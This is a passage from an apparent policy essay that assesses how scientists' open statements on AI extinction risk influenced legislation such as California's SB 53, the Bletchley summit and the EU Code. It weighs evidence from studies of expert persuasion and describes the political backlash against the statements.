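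Campaign groups kept raising the subject with legislators. Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 53, which in California means they promoted the bill and worked with its author. These groups are partly connected to the scientists' statements. The Center for AI Safety organised the one-sentence statement, and its lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047 with two of the three groups.

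Public opinion was too divided to explain a particular law. Bommasani and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians in which 48% were worried or pessimistic about generative AI and 38% were optimistic or excited. Worry on that scale makes it safer for politicians to support regulation, but it doesn't determine whether they require audits or incident reports.

The incidents of 2026 explain most of what Washington did that year, including the September accord and the kill-switch bills, but not SB 53 or the European Code, which were finished before the incidents happened. Security agencies also had their own reasons to want early access to models that could break into government computers, and order 14409 covers only hacking, whereas the scientists worried at least as much about biological weapons and loss of control.

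Fiction was also an influence. Bruce Reed, then Biden's deputy chief of staff, told the Associated Press that the president had found more to worry about after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

### What happened when other scientists spoke up

Nobody seems to have run an experiment on whether an open letter changes a law, and such an experiment would be hard to do. The closest evidence comes from studies of how people and officials respond to expert advice.

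Jonas Hjort and colleagues briefed some Brazilian mayors on research showing that reminder letters get more people to pay their taxes. *How Research Affects Policy* (2021) reported that the briefing made a mayor's municipality 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters. That is a large effect from one meeting, but the policy was cheap, raised money and had no powerful opponents, none of which is true of licensing frontier models.

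Telling the public that scientists agree has less effect. In a study published in 2024, Bojana Većkalov and colleagues tested messages about the scientific consensus on climate change with more than 10,000 people in 27 countries. The messages corrected people's estimates of how many scientists agree and slightly increased their belief in climate change and their worry about it, but did not directly increase support for public action.

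Climate policy also allows a rough comparison between open letters and official assessments. In 1992 about 1,700 scientists signed the *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity*. In 2017 more than 15,000 signed a second notice, which found that the world had made too little progress on every problem in the first except the ozone layer. Governments had agreed on the ozone treaty in 1987, five years before the first warning.

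The IPCC has a better record. Bommasani links its reports closely to the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. Governments nominate its experts and approve its summaries line by line, so rejecting the findings later is awkward. Even so, annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990. Agreement on the science gave negotiators a common starting point but didn't make them willing to pay for a solution.

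The International AI Safety Report is more like an IPCC report than an open letter, but governments do not negotiate its text. Its writers therefore have more freedom, and governments have less reason to feel bound by it.

### Grading the channels

| Channel | Main evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 statements to the Bletchley summit | Sunak announced it eight days after the extinction statement and later quoted the statement, but had other motives | Moderate |
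| Bletchley to the International AI Safety Report | Governments commissioned it there, with Bengio in charge | Strong |
| International AI Safety Report to SB 53, through the California Report | Stated reliance, shared wording and legislators' own account | Strong for the reasoning; weak for particular duties |
| Bengio to the EU Code | He chaired a drafting group, but his own contribution isn't public | Moderate |
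| 2024 paper to laws and company commitments | Mostly too late, with one general citation in the California Report | Weak |
| Statements to Chinese guidance | Some signatories advised the drafters, but official parallels are older | Weak |

A weak grade means the public record contains little evidence of influence. Officials rarely write down what changed their minds, and a private conversation with Bengio or Hinton may have mattered more than anything either scientist published. Memoirs and released government papers could raise some of these grades.

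### Did the statements provoke opposition?

The scientists' statements provoked critics. In October 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto that listed "existential risk" among the ideas he considered enemies of progress. Many researchers who study discrimination and surveillance complained that talk of extinction distracted from the people AI was already harming.

The available evidence goes against that complaint. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three experiments with more than 10,000 participants, published in 2025, in which some people read headlines about AI as an existential threat. Those readers became more worried about catastrophe but remained just as concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured public attitudes, so they don't show whether legislators with limited time were distracted.

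There is some evidence that the statements also provoked a political reaction. Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that he had not come to talk about AI safety, which he said had been "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". If the scientists helped make safety the subject of the Bletchley summit, they also helped set the agenda that Vance rejected.

The statements were probably a minor cause of the reversals in 2025, since most of Biden's executive order had little to do with extreme risk. Organised opposition also grew when legislators proposed binding duties. OpenAI's chief executive signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk in 2023, and his company opposed SB 1047 a year later.
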